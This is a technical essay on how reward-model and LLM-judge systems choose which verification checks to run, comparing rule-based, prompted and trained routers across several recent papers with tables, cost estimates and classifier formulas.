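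A script could choose the right test if the dataset recorded the type of answer. It couldn't choose from the reference answer alone, since "40" might be a number of people or a tower's height in metres. The language model can distinguish these using the question.

It is unknown whether Argos chooses checks better than a script with good labels would. The ablations compare Argos with a reward based only on the final answer, in a small training run of about 1,500 examples. Dropping the scores for points and reasoning lowered accuracy on BLINK, a visual perception benchmark, from 57.6% to 55.8%, but raised it on CounterCurate, a test of spatial relations, from 81.9% to 82.5%. This is modest evidence that the extra scores help, but the comparison doesn't test whether a model should select them.

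### When in a task the trigger fires

A trigger can also depend on how far a task has progressed. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) studied this with coding agents, language models that fix software bugs through a long series of actions such as reading files, editing code and running tests. In a preliminary experiment on 500 tasks, the agent proposed five next actions at certain steps, and a verifier picked one to execute. The verifier did not produce a training reward, so the results apply to reward models only by analogy.

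| Steps at which the verifier ran | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Fixing the bug | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Validating the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

The agent solved more tasks when its work was verified only in the closing phase than when it was verified every fifth step, with about a fifth as many checks. Zou and colleagues conclude that it matters which steps are checked, as well as how many. That is plausible, because the closing phase is the last chance to stop an agent from submitting a bad fix. But the gap of 1.6 points is only eight tasks, and each result with a verifier comes from a single run. Results without a verifier varied by ±1.4 points across three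 runs, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

The table also understates the cost of the phase-based triggers, because it leaves out the cost of having another language model label each step with its phase. The "every fifth step" trigger needs only a counter.

The final SWE-Verifier system does not use the phases. A small trained model scores each action the agent proposes, and the agent considers alternatives only when the score falls below a fixed threshold. The system solved 77.2% of the tasks while verifying 3.4% of steps, at 1.09 times the cost of running without a verifier, not counting the small model's computation. On a subset of 202 tasks, one version of the model solved 72.3% when it verified about 0.5% of steps but only 67.2% when it verified all of them. Results on that subset varied by several points between runs, but the drop is consistent with the concern that needless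 checks can spoil good decisions.

### When a rule is enough

Rules work best on a curated training set, where the developer knows the source of every prompt and has stored the reference answers or tests. The prompts are already labelled by type, so using a prompted router would cost money on every input just to infer the same label, and a trained router would need labelled examples to learn to predict it.

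Rules are also easy to audit. The developer can list the prompts that trigger each check and read a random sample. If a random sample of 100 prompts labelled "biographies" includes no mislabelled ones, the true error rate is probably below 3% (at 95% confidence). Correcting a bad rule may take one line of code, whereas a mistake in a trained router can be hard to locate.

A developer can combine rules with a more flexible router. TIR-Judge, a judge trained to run code while it evaluates responses, still has a rule against tool calls on some prompts.

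### Where rules fail

Prompts from users arrive without labels. Someone who pastes in a function and asks "Why does this crash on an empty list?" supplies no dataset name, reference answer or unit tests. Rules that depend on this data can't fire, so the system falls back on the developer's default. Running no checks would miss the code check, and running all of them would spend compute on a fact check that has little to look up. A language model could label the prompt first, but this would use more compute and add the model's mistakes.

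Some prompts need two checks, but a lookup with one verifier per label runs only one. If the label "biographies" leads only to the fact check, nothing tests the 100-word limit in the Qomolangma prompt. The lookup would also send "Write a Python function that reverses a string in under five lines" only to unit tests, which a twenty-line function could pass. COVERT avoids the problem by giving each task a single capability label, but ordinary prompts often combine several demands.

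Text patterns handle this better, because several can match the same prompt, but they catch only the wordings their author anticipated. "Write a bio of Qomolangma that fits in a text message" and "Write a bio of Qomolangma that I can read aloud in half a minute" both limit the length, but neither gives a word count. The developer can add patterns for these phrases, but users will keep using new ones.

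Patterns can also match when they shouldn't. The prompt "My editor wanted a bio within 100 words, but please give me the long version" contains the usual phrase, so a rule that takes its word limit from that phrase would reward a short answer when the user wants a long one. RewardAgent's constraint check might avoid this mistake, because a language model first identifies the constraints.

Wrong labels are especially harmful in training, because they reward the wrong behaviour every time the prompt comes up. Suppose one of COVERT's "Connection error" tasks were labelled for exact matching. A response that made the right tool call and admitted it couldn't get Tesla's share price would score 0 for correctness, while one that made the same call and happened to guess the stored price would score 1. An audit can miss such errors when they are rare. If 1% of 10,000 tasks had the wrong label, 100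 tasks would reward the wrong behaviour, and a random sample of 100 tasks would have a 37% chance of containing none.

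## Prompting a language model to choose the checks

A language model can classify "a bio that fits in a text message" as a request for a short bio, even though the phrase contains no word count for a text pattern to match. A prompted router also needs no training, so it is usually the quickest way to handle unlabeled prompts.

Peng and colleagues print the full routing prompt for RewardAgent, and Findeis and colleagues print theirs for the Evaluation Agent, which they built at Apple. Both papers are from 2025 and use models that are now old, mainly GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama3-8B.

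### RewardAgent's routing prompt

RewardAgent's router makes a single call to a language model. The prompt contains the user's instruction and a short hand-written entry for each check, giving its name, when to use it and an identifier. The constraint check is for instructions that place extra requirements on the output, such as a word limit, a set layout or required words. The fact check applies if the response "potentially contains claims about factual information or world knowledge". The model replies with the identifier of each check it selects. The prompt includes no worked examples, no instruction to reason and no information about the resources a check uses or how often it is wrong.

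On the Qomolangma prompt, the model should choose both checks. The conditions are less helpful for "How can I calm down before an interview?" A good answer might recommend slow breathing because it lowers the heart rate. That is a factual claim, so a model that applied "potentially" literally would choose the fact check for this prompt and most others.

The condition for selecting the constraint check is also too broad, because the check is meant only for constraints that a program can test. "Write a friendly email to my landlord" contains a requirement on the output, so the router should select the check. The check might then find nothing to test or, worse, write a Python function that searches the email for friendly words.

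### How far the router falls short of a simple rule

Peng and colleagues tested the router on parts of RM-Bench and JudgeBench and on IFBench, which they built. The pairs they used from RM-Bench and JudgeBench include some in which one response is factually wrong. Each of IFBench's 444 pairs has one response that satisfies every constraint in the instruction and another that breaks at least one of them. In their oracle setting, RewardAgent runs only the fact check on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and only the constraint check on IFBench.

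The table compares the two settings with ArmoRM, the reward model that supplies the base score. The last column gives the router's gain over ArmoRM as a share of the oracle setting's gain.

| Language model | Benchmark | ArmoRM alone | Prompted router | Oracle setting | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | RM-Bench | 55.7% | 73.1% | 76.7% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | JudgeBench | 51.9% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 90% |
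| GPT-4o mini | IFBench | 62.9% | 75.5% | 77.5% | 86% |
| Llama3-8B | RM-Bench | 55.7% | 66.4% | 79.5% | 45% |
| Llama3-8B | JudgeBench | 51.9% | 52.9% | 73.1% | 5% |
| Llama3-8B | IFBench | 62.9% | 66.9% | 68.5% | 72% |

The gap between the router and the oracle setting depended heavily on the model. With GPT-4o mini, the router came within two to four points of the oracle setting, and the difference on IFBench was only about nine pairs. With Llama3-8B, it fell 13 points short on RM-Bench and 20 points short on JudgeBench.

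The "oracle" setting assigns one check to each benchmark, as a rule based on the dataset label would. The name is generous, because the setting doesn't use the right answers or choose checks for each pair. The prompted router did worse than this rule in all six comparisons. Choosing checks with knowledge of the right answers could only do better than the rule, for instance by adding the fact check on IFBench pairs where the worse response also contains a factual error.

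Peng and colleagues also don't report the accuracy of running both checks on every pair, so we can't tell whether the router was more or less accurate than that fixed set, or how much room for improvement remains.

The paper doesn't report which checks the Llama3-8B router called, so it isn't clear what went wrong. The model may have failed to return usable identifiers. When it judged JudgeBench pairs directly, without checks, it scored 2.6%, where guessing would give 50%, so it probably often gave no valid verdict. The router's 52.9% on JudgeBench is also close to ArmoRM's 51.9%, as one would expect if the fact check rarely ran.

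Another possible explanation is that the router called checks that weren't needed. When Peng and colleagues replaced the constraint check with a score that Llama3-8B gave directly, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 52.9% to 57.5%. That would make sense if the router had been calling the constraint check on questions of fact. But the same replacement lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 66.4% to 58.0%, so the evidence is mixed.

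The oracle results for Llama3-8B are also odd. On both factual benchmarks they are about three points higher than those for GPT-4o mini, even though GPT-4o mini is a much better judge without the checks. The paper doesn't explain this, and I wouldn't rely on a 20-point gap until someone has reproduced it.

The quality of the checks mattered more than the routing, at least with GPT-4o mini. Replacing the fact check with a direct score lowered results by 19 points on RM-Bench and 15 on JudgeBench, and replacing the constraint check lowered them by 15 on IFBench. If the prompted router had matched the rule, results would have risen by two to four points. A developer with a capable router and mediocre checks should probably improve the checks first.

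### How Apple's Evaluation Agent chooses its tools

Findeis and colleagues call their checks tools. Their router asks the model set questions and uses ordinary code to choose the tools from the answers, instead of asking the model to name the tools.

The code check and the maths check have one question each, on whether the text might benefit from running code and whether it contains maths worth checking carefully. The fact check has five:

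- Does the text contain facts that a web search could check?
- Could the text come from a wiki page?
- Is it a solution to a maths problem?
- Does it give a word count?
- How confident is the model, from 0 to 5, that a web search would help pick the better response?

The last question comes with hints, for example that a search can confirm a celebrity's birthday but not a word count, and that it doesn't help with maths. The questions about maths and word counts are presumably there to stop the fact check from running on responses that involve either. The model returns its answers in a fixed JSON format, which makes them easier for the code to parse.

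After the selected tools have run, a language model reads the prompt, both responses and the tools' findings, then picks the better response. RewardAgent instead uses a formula to add points for each check. A language model can ignore an irrelevant finding, though it doesn't always do so.

Findeis and colleagues give no prices. They say only that the agent's steps used most of the computing in their experiments. This is unsurprising, because the fact check splits a response into separate facts, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, searches the web up to three times per fact, and decides whether the results support it. A response with 20 facts takes at least 41 model calls and up to 60 searches, so a pair of such responses takes at least 82 model calls.

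Routing the same pair takes two calls. If every call counts equally, avoiding a needless fact check on one pair in 41 would save as many calls as the router adds.

### Where the tools helped

Findeis and colleagues added the agent to several ordinary judges, which also served as its fallback. The simplest judges just ask a model to pick the better text. ArenaHard is a longer prompt that asks the model to write its own answer before comparing the two responses.

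| Response pairs | Ordinary judge | Judge alone | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact: 100 pairs with planted factual errors | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| LongFact | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |
| APPS: 310 pairs of hard programming solutions | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| APPS | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH: 483 pairs of maths solutions | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
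| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 87.9% | 92.6% |

On LongFact, the ArenaHard judge prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 78% without any web searches. The tools then added two points, or two of the 100 pairs. Trying a better judge prompt before building a router takes little work, and a better prompt also improves the fallback.

The gains on APPS are much larger, partly because the judges started below chance. GPT-4 wrote the wrong solutions, while the right ones came with the dataset, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges preferred the style of model-written code. Running the code corrected for that bias, so a judge without it would have had less room to improve.

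In maths, the agent did well on RewardMATH. But on 116 GSM8K problems that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its agreement with the labels stayed around 56%, and ArenaHard without tools beat every version of the agent.

On simple programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark, the agent lowered accuracy by up to nine points. The GPT-4-class judges were already right on more than 97% of these pairs, so there was almost nothing to correct, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that running the code added noise. The code check is relevant to programming tasks, so a router that chooses checks only by relevance will run it. To skip the check, the router would also need an estimate of how likely the judge is to be wrong.

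### What the router got wrong

The agent almost always recognised the kinds of response it was built for. It reverted to the ordinary judge on 0.2% of APPS pairs, 0.3% of GSM8K pairs and 2.2% of LongFact pairs. It therefore called some tool on nearly every pair, but these figures don't measure whether it called the right one.

On 1,554 RewardBench pairs outside those areas, mostly general chat and safety, the agent reverted to the ordinary judge's verdict 73.9% of the time and ran tools on the other 26.1%. Its accuracy was at most about two points lower than the judge's. Any loss comes entirely from the pairs on which it ran tools, so a two-point loss overall would be a loss of nearly eight points on those pairs.

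Findeis and colleagues tried to find out why by inspecting 30 of these pairs on which the agent had used tools and given a wrong verdict. In nine cases, the agent had chosen an unsuitable tool. In 18 cases, the ordinary judge was also wrong, so the tools had failed to fix an existing error. Six cases fell into both groups, so the ordinary judge was right in only three of the nine cases where the agent chose an unsuitable tool. Nine cases fell into neither group.

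A better choice among the existing tools would therefore have fixed few of these errors. Running no tools might have fixed up to 12, because the ordinary judge was apparently right on the pairs outside the group of 18. The sample doesn't measure the router's overall accuracy, because it leaves out pairs where the tools helped or the router missed a useful check.

### Letting the model choose freely

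Findeis and colleagues also tried a simpler design in which they gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search and let it decide when to use them. They tested this on four datasets with the simple judge prompt and the ArenaHard prompt. Accuracy was about the same as without tools, or worse. With the ArenaHard prompt, the model often didn't follow the required output format, so many pairs had no usable verdict.

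Early versions of the Evaluation Agent also gave the model more freedom and proved unreliable. This supports using set questions and fixed output fields with a model of GPT-4o's ability. The effect of the routing questions alone is unclear, because the simpler design also lacked the agent's tool prompts and final comparison step. A newer model, or one trained to use tools while judging, might need less guidance.

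### Do newer models choose better?

*RLAR* tested newer models on the related task of choosing a reward model from a pool of 50, using about 400 items from RewardBench 2. The category scores imply 398 items, so the percentages can be converted into counts.

| Selection method | Accuracy | Items gained over the best single model | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 87.19% | 0 | 0% |
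| GPT-4o | 88.19% | 4 | 16% |
| GLM-4.6 | 88.69% | 6 | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.44% | 13 | 52% |
| Best possible choice | 93.47% | 25 | 100% |

GPT-5.1 captured about half of the headroom, and GPT-4o captured a sixth. Shihab and colleagues found that routers between language models captured much less than GPT-5.1 did, 7.5% to 14.4%, but those routers couldn't read the responses, while RLAR's could. Most of GPT-5.1's gain came from factuality, where it got five more items right, and from precise instructions and maths, where it got four more right in each.

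The difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o is only nine items, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The task is also easier than routing checks in one respect, because the model never has to decide that no check is worth running. I expect a current model to do better than GPT-4o mini in RewardAgent, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would match the one-check rule. Repeating RewardAgent's comparison with a current model would be an inexpensive way to test that directly.

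*RLAR* also compares prompted selection with a hand-written rule by training models with each. The rule used exact matching for maths, unit tests for code, a mixture of two scores for translation and the Skywork reward model for chat. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.7 across the benchmarks after training with RLAR and 33.6 after training with the rule. Qwen3-8B averaged 47.2 with RLAR and 44.4 with the rule. But RLAR's language model could also write new scripts and download specialised reward models, so it had different checks available from the rule. The researchers attribute some of the advantage to extra test cases and format checks. The results favour RLAR as a whole system, but they don't show that prompted selection beats a rule when both have the same checks.

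The system also used 23.7 million tokens and 72 hours of GPU time over 80 training steps, compared with about 120 million tokens and more than 288 hours when GPT-5 judged every response. Small reward models on the researchers' own hardware did much of the scoring, so adding the system to a setup that already relies on a small reward model is unlikely to bring similar savings.

RLAR's usage figures suggest that a prompted router may neglect scripts, even though they take little compute. Learned reward models received 96.4% of the calls, although the training data included many maths and code prompts for which a script could have tested the answer. RLAR also reports that a significant proportion of samples went to a numerical check, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Even so, it would be worth counting how often a prompted router picks each check for each type of prompt.

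### Wording the conditions of use

Findeis and colleagues recommend keeping each tool's domain narrow and running it only where there is good reason to expect an improvement. RewardAgent's "potentially contains claims" does the opposite. For a router that reads both responses, a narrower condition for the fact check might be:

> Use the fact check if the responses disagree about a name, date, number or event that a web search could settle. Do not use it for arithmetic, fiction or word counts.

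This wording is untested. It follows the Evaluation Agent in naming cases where the check doesn't help, and it mentions a disagreement because RewardAgent's fact check covers only disagreements. A router given only the prompt can't apply this wording and would have to judge whether a good answer depends on facts of this kind.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) sets a stricter standard for a different purpose. During the training of AI agents, GPT-5 Nano judges whether each tool call was necessary. A call counts as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer the question correctly without the tool, however reasonable the call looks. A reward system with an equivalent standard would run a check only if the general score alone would probably be higher for the wrong response.

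A language model can't apply that standard unless it knows where the general score tends to fail. The developer can measure this on labelled pairs and put the result in the prompt. For the code check, the developer could write that the judge is right on 97% of short programming exercises and that the check is meant for longer problems. This might have prevented some of the losses on HumanEval. Including these results makes the prompt specific to one judge, so the developer would have to measure again after replacing the judge.

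A condition should also describe what the check can test. For example, the condition "Use the constraint check if a script could test the requirement" would exclude the friendly email. Small changes in wording may shift the router's choices, so the developer should test any new version on saved examples before using it.

### Allowing more than one check

Running one check per benchmark beat the prompted router on all three of RewardAgent's benchmarks. IFBench was designed to test constraints, and the other two were chosen because they include factual errors. A user's prompt can easily involve both constraints and facts, as the Qomolangma prompt does, so these results are not good evidence for limiting each input to one check.

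Asking the model for a separate yes-or-no decision on each check works better than asking it for the single best check, but a needless check could then outweigh a useful one. In 264 of the 444 IFBench pairs, the worse response breaks only one of three to five constraints. If the constraint check tested all of them correctly, it would put the better response ahead by only 0.2 to 0.33 points. A needless fact check that favoured the worse response by half a point would cancel that lead.

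A developer who adds scores together may therefore need to give the fact check a lower weight, or count its score only when it finds a real contradiction. The Evaluation Agent avoids fixed weights by leaving the final comparison to a language model, but the errors on safety prompts show that this model can give irrelevant findings too much weight.

### Choosing the fallback

RLAR uses the Skywork reward model when it can't find a specialised one. Similarly, RewardAgent falls back on ArmoRM, and the Evaluation Agent falls back on its ordinary judge. In each case the fallback handles a large share of ordinary chat, so its quality matters at least as much as that of any one check.

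The router's output format should also distinguish a decision to run no checks from a failed reply. In RewardAgent, a reply without identifiers means that no check is needed, but a garbled reply may also lack identifiers. An explicit "none" option would solve the problem. The system could then retry unreadable replies, and the developer could count them. With a small model like Llama3-8B, the count might have shown that failed replies accounted for much of the gap on JudgeBench.

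When only one response qualifies for a tool, the Evaluation Agent makes a random choice, which limits needless calls but means the same pair can get a different verdict on a second run. Running the check on both responses whenever either one qualifies would be more consistent. This takes more compute, so a developer might reserve it for checks that need little compute and use the fallback for the others.

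Developers can also use records of the fallback to find gaps in the catalogue. In RLAR, 91% of the instructions for which the system found no specialised reward model involved writing essays or filling in missing passages. A developer who saw the same pattern could add a check for essays or try a better general judge for them.

### Handling refusals

Some of the Evaluation Agent's clearest mistakes involved prompts that a model should refuse. The router called the fact check, and the final judge then chose the more factually correct response over the refusal. RewardAgent's prompt could lead to the same mistake. If a user asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door, a detailed answer contains claims about pins and springs that a fact check can confirm. A refusal contains no such claims, so it may earn no points for accuracy.

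Findeis and colleagues suggest adding a safety tool that detects harmful prompts and signals to the judge that a refusal is probably better. They did not build or test the tool, but they estimate that it would apply to 740 of the 1,554 RewardBench pairs outside the agent's main areas.

A simpler option is to ask the router first whether a refusal might be the right response. If so, the system would skip the fact check and rely on the general score. Reward models often judge safety well already. The Skywork model, for example, scores 96.7% on safety in RewardBench 2. Skipping the check also does less damage than running a safety tool when the router misjudges the prompt. If it mistook "How do I kill a Python process?" for a dangerous request, the system would miss one fact check, whereas a safety tool might reward a pointless refusal.

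## Training a classifier to choose the checks

A prompted router can account for where the general score tends to fail only if the developer writes this into the prompt, but a trained router learns it from examples. For each check in the catalogue, a small classifier estimates the chance that running the check will correct the verdict, and ordinary code weighs that chance against the resources the check uses.

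RouteAudit trained six families of routers to choose verifiers, and none beat the best fixed set. Results are more encouraging on related problems, such as choosing a reward model or deciding whether a judge should reason before it answers. The same procedure can be applied to choosing checks, but it needs different training labels.

### From records to labels

The developer can reuse the saved results from the headroom measurement, in which every check ran on every labelled pair. With $z_i(S)$ as before (1 for a right verdict on pair $i$ with checks $S$, 0 for a wrong one), the effect of adding check $j$ to the base score is

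$$d_{ij} = z_i(\{j\}) - z_i(\varnothing)$$

A check scores 1 if it corrects the verdict, −1 if it makes a correct verdict wrong, and 0 if it changes nothing. The label is 1 when the check corrects the verdict and 0 otherwise. The table shows five invented records for a catalogue with a fact check and a constraint check.

| Prompt | Base score alone | With fact check | With constraint check | Fact label | Constraint label |
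|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a bio of Qomolangma within 100 words" | Wrong | Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| "Write a bio of Marie Curie within 100 words" | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" | Right | Right | Right | 0 | 0 |
| "Explain in three bullet points how vaccines work" | Right | Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 |
| "Write a poem about autumn without the letter z" | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 |

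Both Curie bios stay within the limit, but the worse one has the wrong birth year, so only the fact check helps identify the better one. On the vaccine prompt, the fact check returned poor evidence, which changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

Labels based on what each prompt is about would be quite different from those in the table. Every prompt except the poem involves facts, and every prompt except the Berlin Wall question states a constraint. A router that followed these topic labels would make eight calls on the five pairs and get the vaccine pair wrong, while one that followed the table's labels would make four calls and get all five right.

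A person or a language model can assign topic labels from the prompt alone, without running any checks, and the labels stay valid when the developer changes the base score. Labels that record which check helped apply to only one base score, so the developer has to recompute them after a change. This is not too hard in an additive system like RewardAgent, because the developer can reuse the saved check results and only has to rescore the pairs with the new reward model before recomputing the labels.

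Another option is to label a check by whether its own verdict was right. This suits a router that must always pick exactly one reward model. But a router that chooses checks would learn to make needless calls, because the Berlin Wall fact check would count as a success even though the base score was already right.

Labelling each check separately can teach the router to run unnecessary checks. Either check is enough to correct the verdict on the Qomolangma pair, but both get a label of 1. The developer can instead find the set of checks with the highest net value $u_i(S)$ for each pair and give a label of 1 to the checks in that set. At the earlier prices, the fact check (\$0.02) then gets a label of 0 for this pair and the constraint check (\$0.004) gets a label of 1. This method also finds pairs where two checks correct the verdict only when run together.

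One trained classifier did no better than random choice, perhaps partly because its labels were poorly chosen. In *LASeR*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024) built the classifier as a baseline for their own router, LASER. They ran four reward models on 2,985 examples from RewardBench and labelled each prompt with the model that ranked its two responses correctly by the widest margin. When they used the classifier to choose reward models while training Llama-3-8B, the trained model averaged 74.60% on three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 74.74% when they chose reward models at random.

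The margins came from log-likelihoods, which may not be on the same scale across models, so a reward model with widely spread scores could be chosen as the label for many pairs without being more reliable. Each label also leaves out whether other reward models were right on the same pair. But the dataset was small and differed from the prompts used in training, so the labels may not be the main cause.

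### Fitting the classifier and setting thresholds

A small encoder turns each input $i$ into a vector $\mathbf{h}_i$. The classifier has one output per check:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{h}_i + b_j)}}$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ and the offset $b_j$ belong to check $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the estimated chance that the check will correct the verdict. Training adjusts the encoder, weights and offsets to minimise the cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions most. Writing $\ell_{ij}$ for the label, the loss for one input and one check is

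$$-\ell_{ij} \log p_{ij} - (1-\ell_{ij}) \log (1-p_{ij})$$

The outputs don't have to add up to 1, so the router can select several checks or none.

The threshold for running a check should depend on what each error costs. If a corrected verdict is worth $V$ to the developer and the check costs $c_j$, running it pays when $p_{ij} V > c_j$, or $p_{ij} > c_j / V$. With $V$ = \$0.10, the threshold is 20% for the fact check and 4% for the constraint check. The usual 50% threshold would skip many checks that are worth running.

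The threshold should be higher if the check can also spoil a verdict. With $q_{ij}$ as the chance of that, the condition becomes

$$p_{ij} - q_{ij} > \frac{c_j}{V}$$

In the earlier accuracy example, the fact check spoiled 4% of verdicts, which would raise its threshold from 20% to 24%. Using this average assumes that the risk is the same for every pair. A developer with enough data could instead train another output for each check to predict which pairs' verdicts it will spoil.

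These formulas assume that a prediction of 20% is right about 20% of the time, but classifiers are often over- or underconfident. It is safer to try a range of thresholds on labelled pairs that the classifier hasn't seen and keep the one with the highest net value.

The classifier needs many pairs because most checks leave most verdicts unchanged. If the fact check corrects 10% of verdicts, 1,000 pairs give only 100 positive examples. Wu and Lu trained their router, which chooses among reward models, on 50,402 pairs from existing datasets. Running both checks on that many pairs would cost about \$1,200 at the prices above and yield roughly 5,000 positive examples for the fact check.

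### Deciding whether a judge should reason

A judge that reasons at length uses more compute than one that answers directly, and the extra reasoning doesn't always help. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a router, RACER, to decide when a judge should reason at length. That decision resembles choosing whether to run a check more closely than choosing among reward models does, because the router can skip the extra step.

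They ran Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning on labelled pairs and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it used. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, but it helped little on safety and knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy there. For their main tests, they took 20,000 pairs from a general preference dataset and added 20,000 on maths and code, because the general dataset had too few of these. They then trained a four-layer network to choose whether the judge should reason, based on an embedding of the prompt and both responses.

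RACER doesn't require the developer to specify how much an error matters relative to cost. It maximises accuracy subject to a limit on average cost, and training adjusts $\lambda$, the weight on cost in the net-value formula, to stay within that limit. On data like its training data, RACER matched or beat the judge that always reasoned, at roughly half the cost. On three test sets, with a 4-billion-parameter judge, it averaged 85.8%, compared with 84.7% for an existing type of router at the same cost. The gain over other trained routers was modest, but choosing when to reason was clearly worthwhile.

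A compute budget set on one dataset may be too small for another. In one experiment, reasoning used 3.4 times as many tokens as a direct answer on the training data and 4.7 times as many on the test data. To allow for such changes, RACER gives extra weight during training to examples that use many tokens and to those where the chosen mode gives a wrong verdict. In this experiment, the version that gave extra weight only to high-token examples stayed within budget but was less accurate than the version with no extra weighting. A fact check that takes more compute for each additional claim could also exceed its budget on a dataset whose responses contain more claims.

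### When topic labels are enough

Topic labels can work well if the topics are far apart. *ORACLE* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2026), whose name is unrelated to oracle selection, describes a router that assigns tasks for AI agents to different language models. After each task, a verifier decides whether the model succeeded, and the router uses the result to help choose models for later tasks. The verifiers don't score responses for a reward model.

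The system has to pick a suitable verifier for each task. It uses software tests for bug fixes from SWE-bench, a check of the environment's final state for customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, and tests inside a container for command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench.

Raj and colleagues call the component that picks the verifier a task classifier, but they don't train it. An off-the-shelf embedding model, bge-m3, turns the first request of a task into a vector $e$. For each verifier $v$, the system averages the vectors of five example requests into a prototype $\mu_v$ and chooses the verifier whose prototype is most similar:

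$$v^* = \arg\max_v \; \cos(e, \mu_v)$$

This method picked the right verifier for 98.0% of SWE-bench tasks, 99.0% of τ²-bench tasks, 97.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and 93.6% of tasks from the older version of Terminal-Bench, averaged over 200 random draws of the examples. With only one example per verifier, accuracy on the two Terminal-Bench versions fell to 76%.

This is impressive for so little effort, but the classes are very easy to tell apart. Each consists of one benchmark or two versions of one, and a bug report looks nothing like a request to change a flight. A rule based on the dataset label would have made these choices without any errors. The result doesn't show that a classifier could separate the Qomolangma and Curie prompts in the table above, which are nearly identical but have different labels.

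The system solved about 7 percentage points more of the tasks at the same cost when the classifier chose the verifiers than when the software-patch verifier checked every task. That verifier marked all τ²-bench and Terminal-Bench tasks, nearly four fifths of the total, as failures because they don't produce a patch. The table shows how many points each kind of feedback added compared with choosing the language model at random.

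| Task type | Patch verifier only | Verifier chosen by classifier | Best fixed verifier for this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | +17.9 | +17.9 | +18.0 |
| τ²-bench | −0.2 | +8.9 | +9.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +0.1 | +9.9 | +10.0 |

On SWE-bench, where the patch verifier works, the classifier added nothing. The 7 points come from replacing a verifier that couldn't assess most of the tasks, so they are a poor guide to the gain from routing between checks that all give usable results. The experiment supports the nearest-prototype method, however, as a lightweight substitute for missing dataset labels, because it came within 0.5 points of the best fixed verifier for each type.

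### BayesianRouter: learning which reward model to trust

BayesianRouter (Wu and Lu) is the most thoroughly measured trained router in reward modelling, though it chooses among four small reward models rather than among checks. It combines an offline router, trained once on labelled pairs, with an online router that keeps learning while the policy model trains.

The offline router learns from a record of which reward models picked the right response on each labelled pair. Its encoder is a language model with 135 million parameters. It reads the prompt with one response to produce a vector $\mathbf{e}$, then the prompt with the other response to produce $\mathbf{e}'$. A single network layer combines them:

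$$\mathbf{h} = \text{MLP}\left(\left[\mathbf{e} + \mathbf{e}' \, ; \, |\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{e}'|\right]\right)$$

The sum captures what the two responses have in common, and the absolute difference how they differ. Swapping the responses changes neither, so their order can't affect the router's choice. A router that chooses checks could use the same encoding. In the Curie example, the difference term might help it detect that the bios disagree about something.

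The router learns a vector $E_n$ for each reward model $n$ and uses it to compute an ability score, $s_n = \mathbf{h} \cdot E_n$. It selects the model with the highest score. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but the contestants are now reward models instead of responses. Whenever model $n$ was right on a pair and model $m$ was wrong, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_n - s_m)}}$$

This pushes $s_n$ above $s_m$ for similar pairs. The pair gives three such comparisons if three of the four models were right, and none if all four were right or all four were wrong.

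To use those pairs as well, Wu and Lu added a classification output for each reward model to predict whether that model will be right. It has a weight of 0.2 in the training loss and is not used to make the final choice. Removing it lowered the router's accuracy by about 0.6 points on both test sets.

For choosing checks, the classification outputs would be more useful than the Bradley-Terry scores. A classification output estimates a probability, which the router can compare with a threshold. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change the loss. The scores can therefore rank the checks, but they can't show whether even the best one is worth running.

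### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Wu and Lu tested the offline router on 1,723 pairs from HelpSteer3, one of its training datasets, and on 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2, which was not used in training. They kept only pairs that at least one reward model got right, so oracle selection would score 100% on both.

| Selection method | HelpSteer3 (familiar) | RewardBench 2 (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
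| Random choice | 79.80% | 84.48% |
| Majority vote of all four | 83.17% | 85.64% |
| Best single reward model | 81.43% | 87.65% |
| Offline router | 90.31% | 87.92% |

On familiar data, the router captured 48% of the headroom with one reward-model call per pair, compared with four for a majority vote. This is strong evidence that a classifier can learn where different scorers succeed. On unfamiliar data, the router captured 2% of the headroom, a gain of 0.27 points, or only eight pairs.

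Gains and losses in individual RewardBench 2 categories are larger than the overall figure suggests. The table below compares the router in each category with GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the best single model overall. The pair counts are calculated from the reported percentages. The last column gives the score of the best reward model for that category.

| Category | Pairs | Best single model overall | Router | Difference in pairs | Best model in the category |
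|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 957 | 84.33% | 84.85% | +5 | 84.33% |
| Precise instructions | 282 | 68.44% | 65.60% | −8 | 70.92% |
| Maths | 372 | 81.18% | 86.83% | +21 | 90.05% |
| Safety | 1,000 | 96.00% | 96.20% | +2 | 97.60% |
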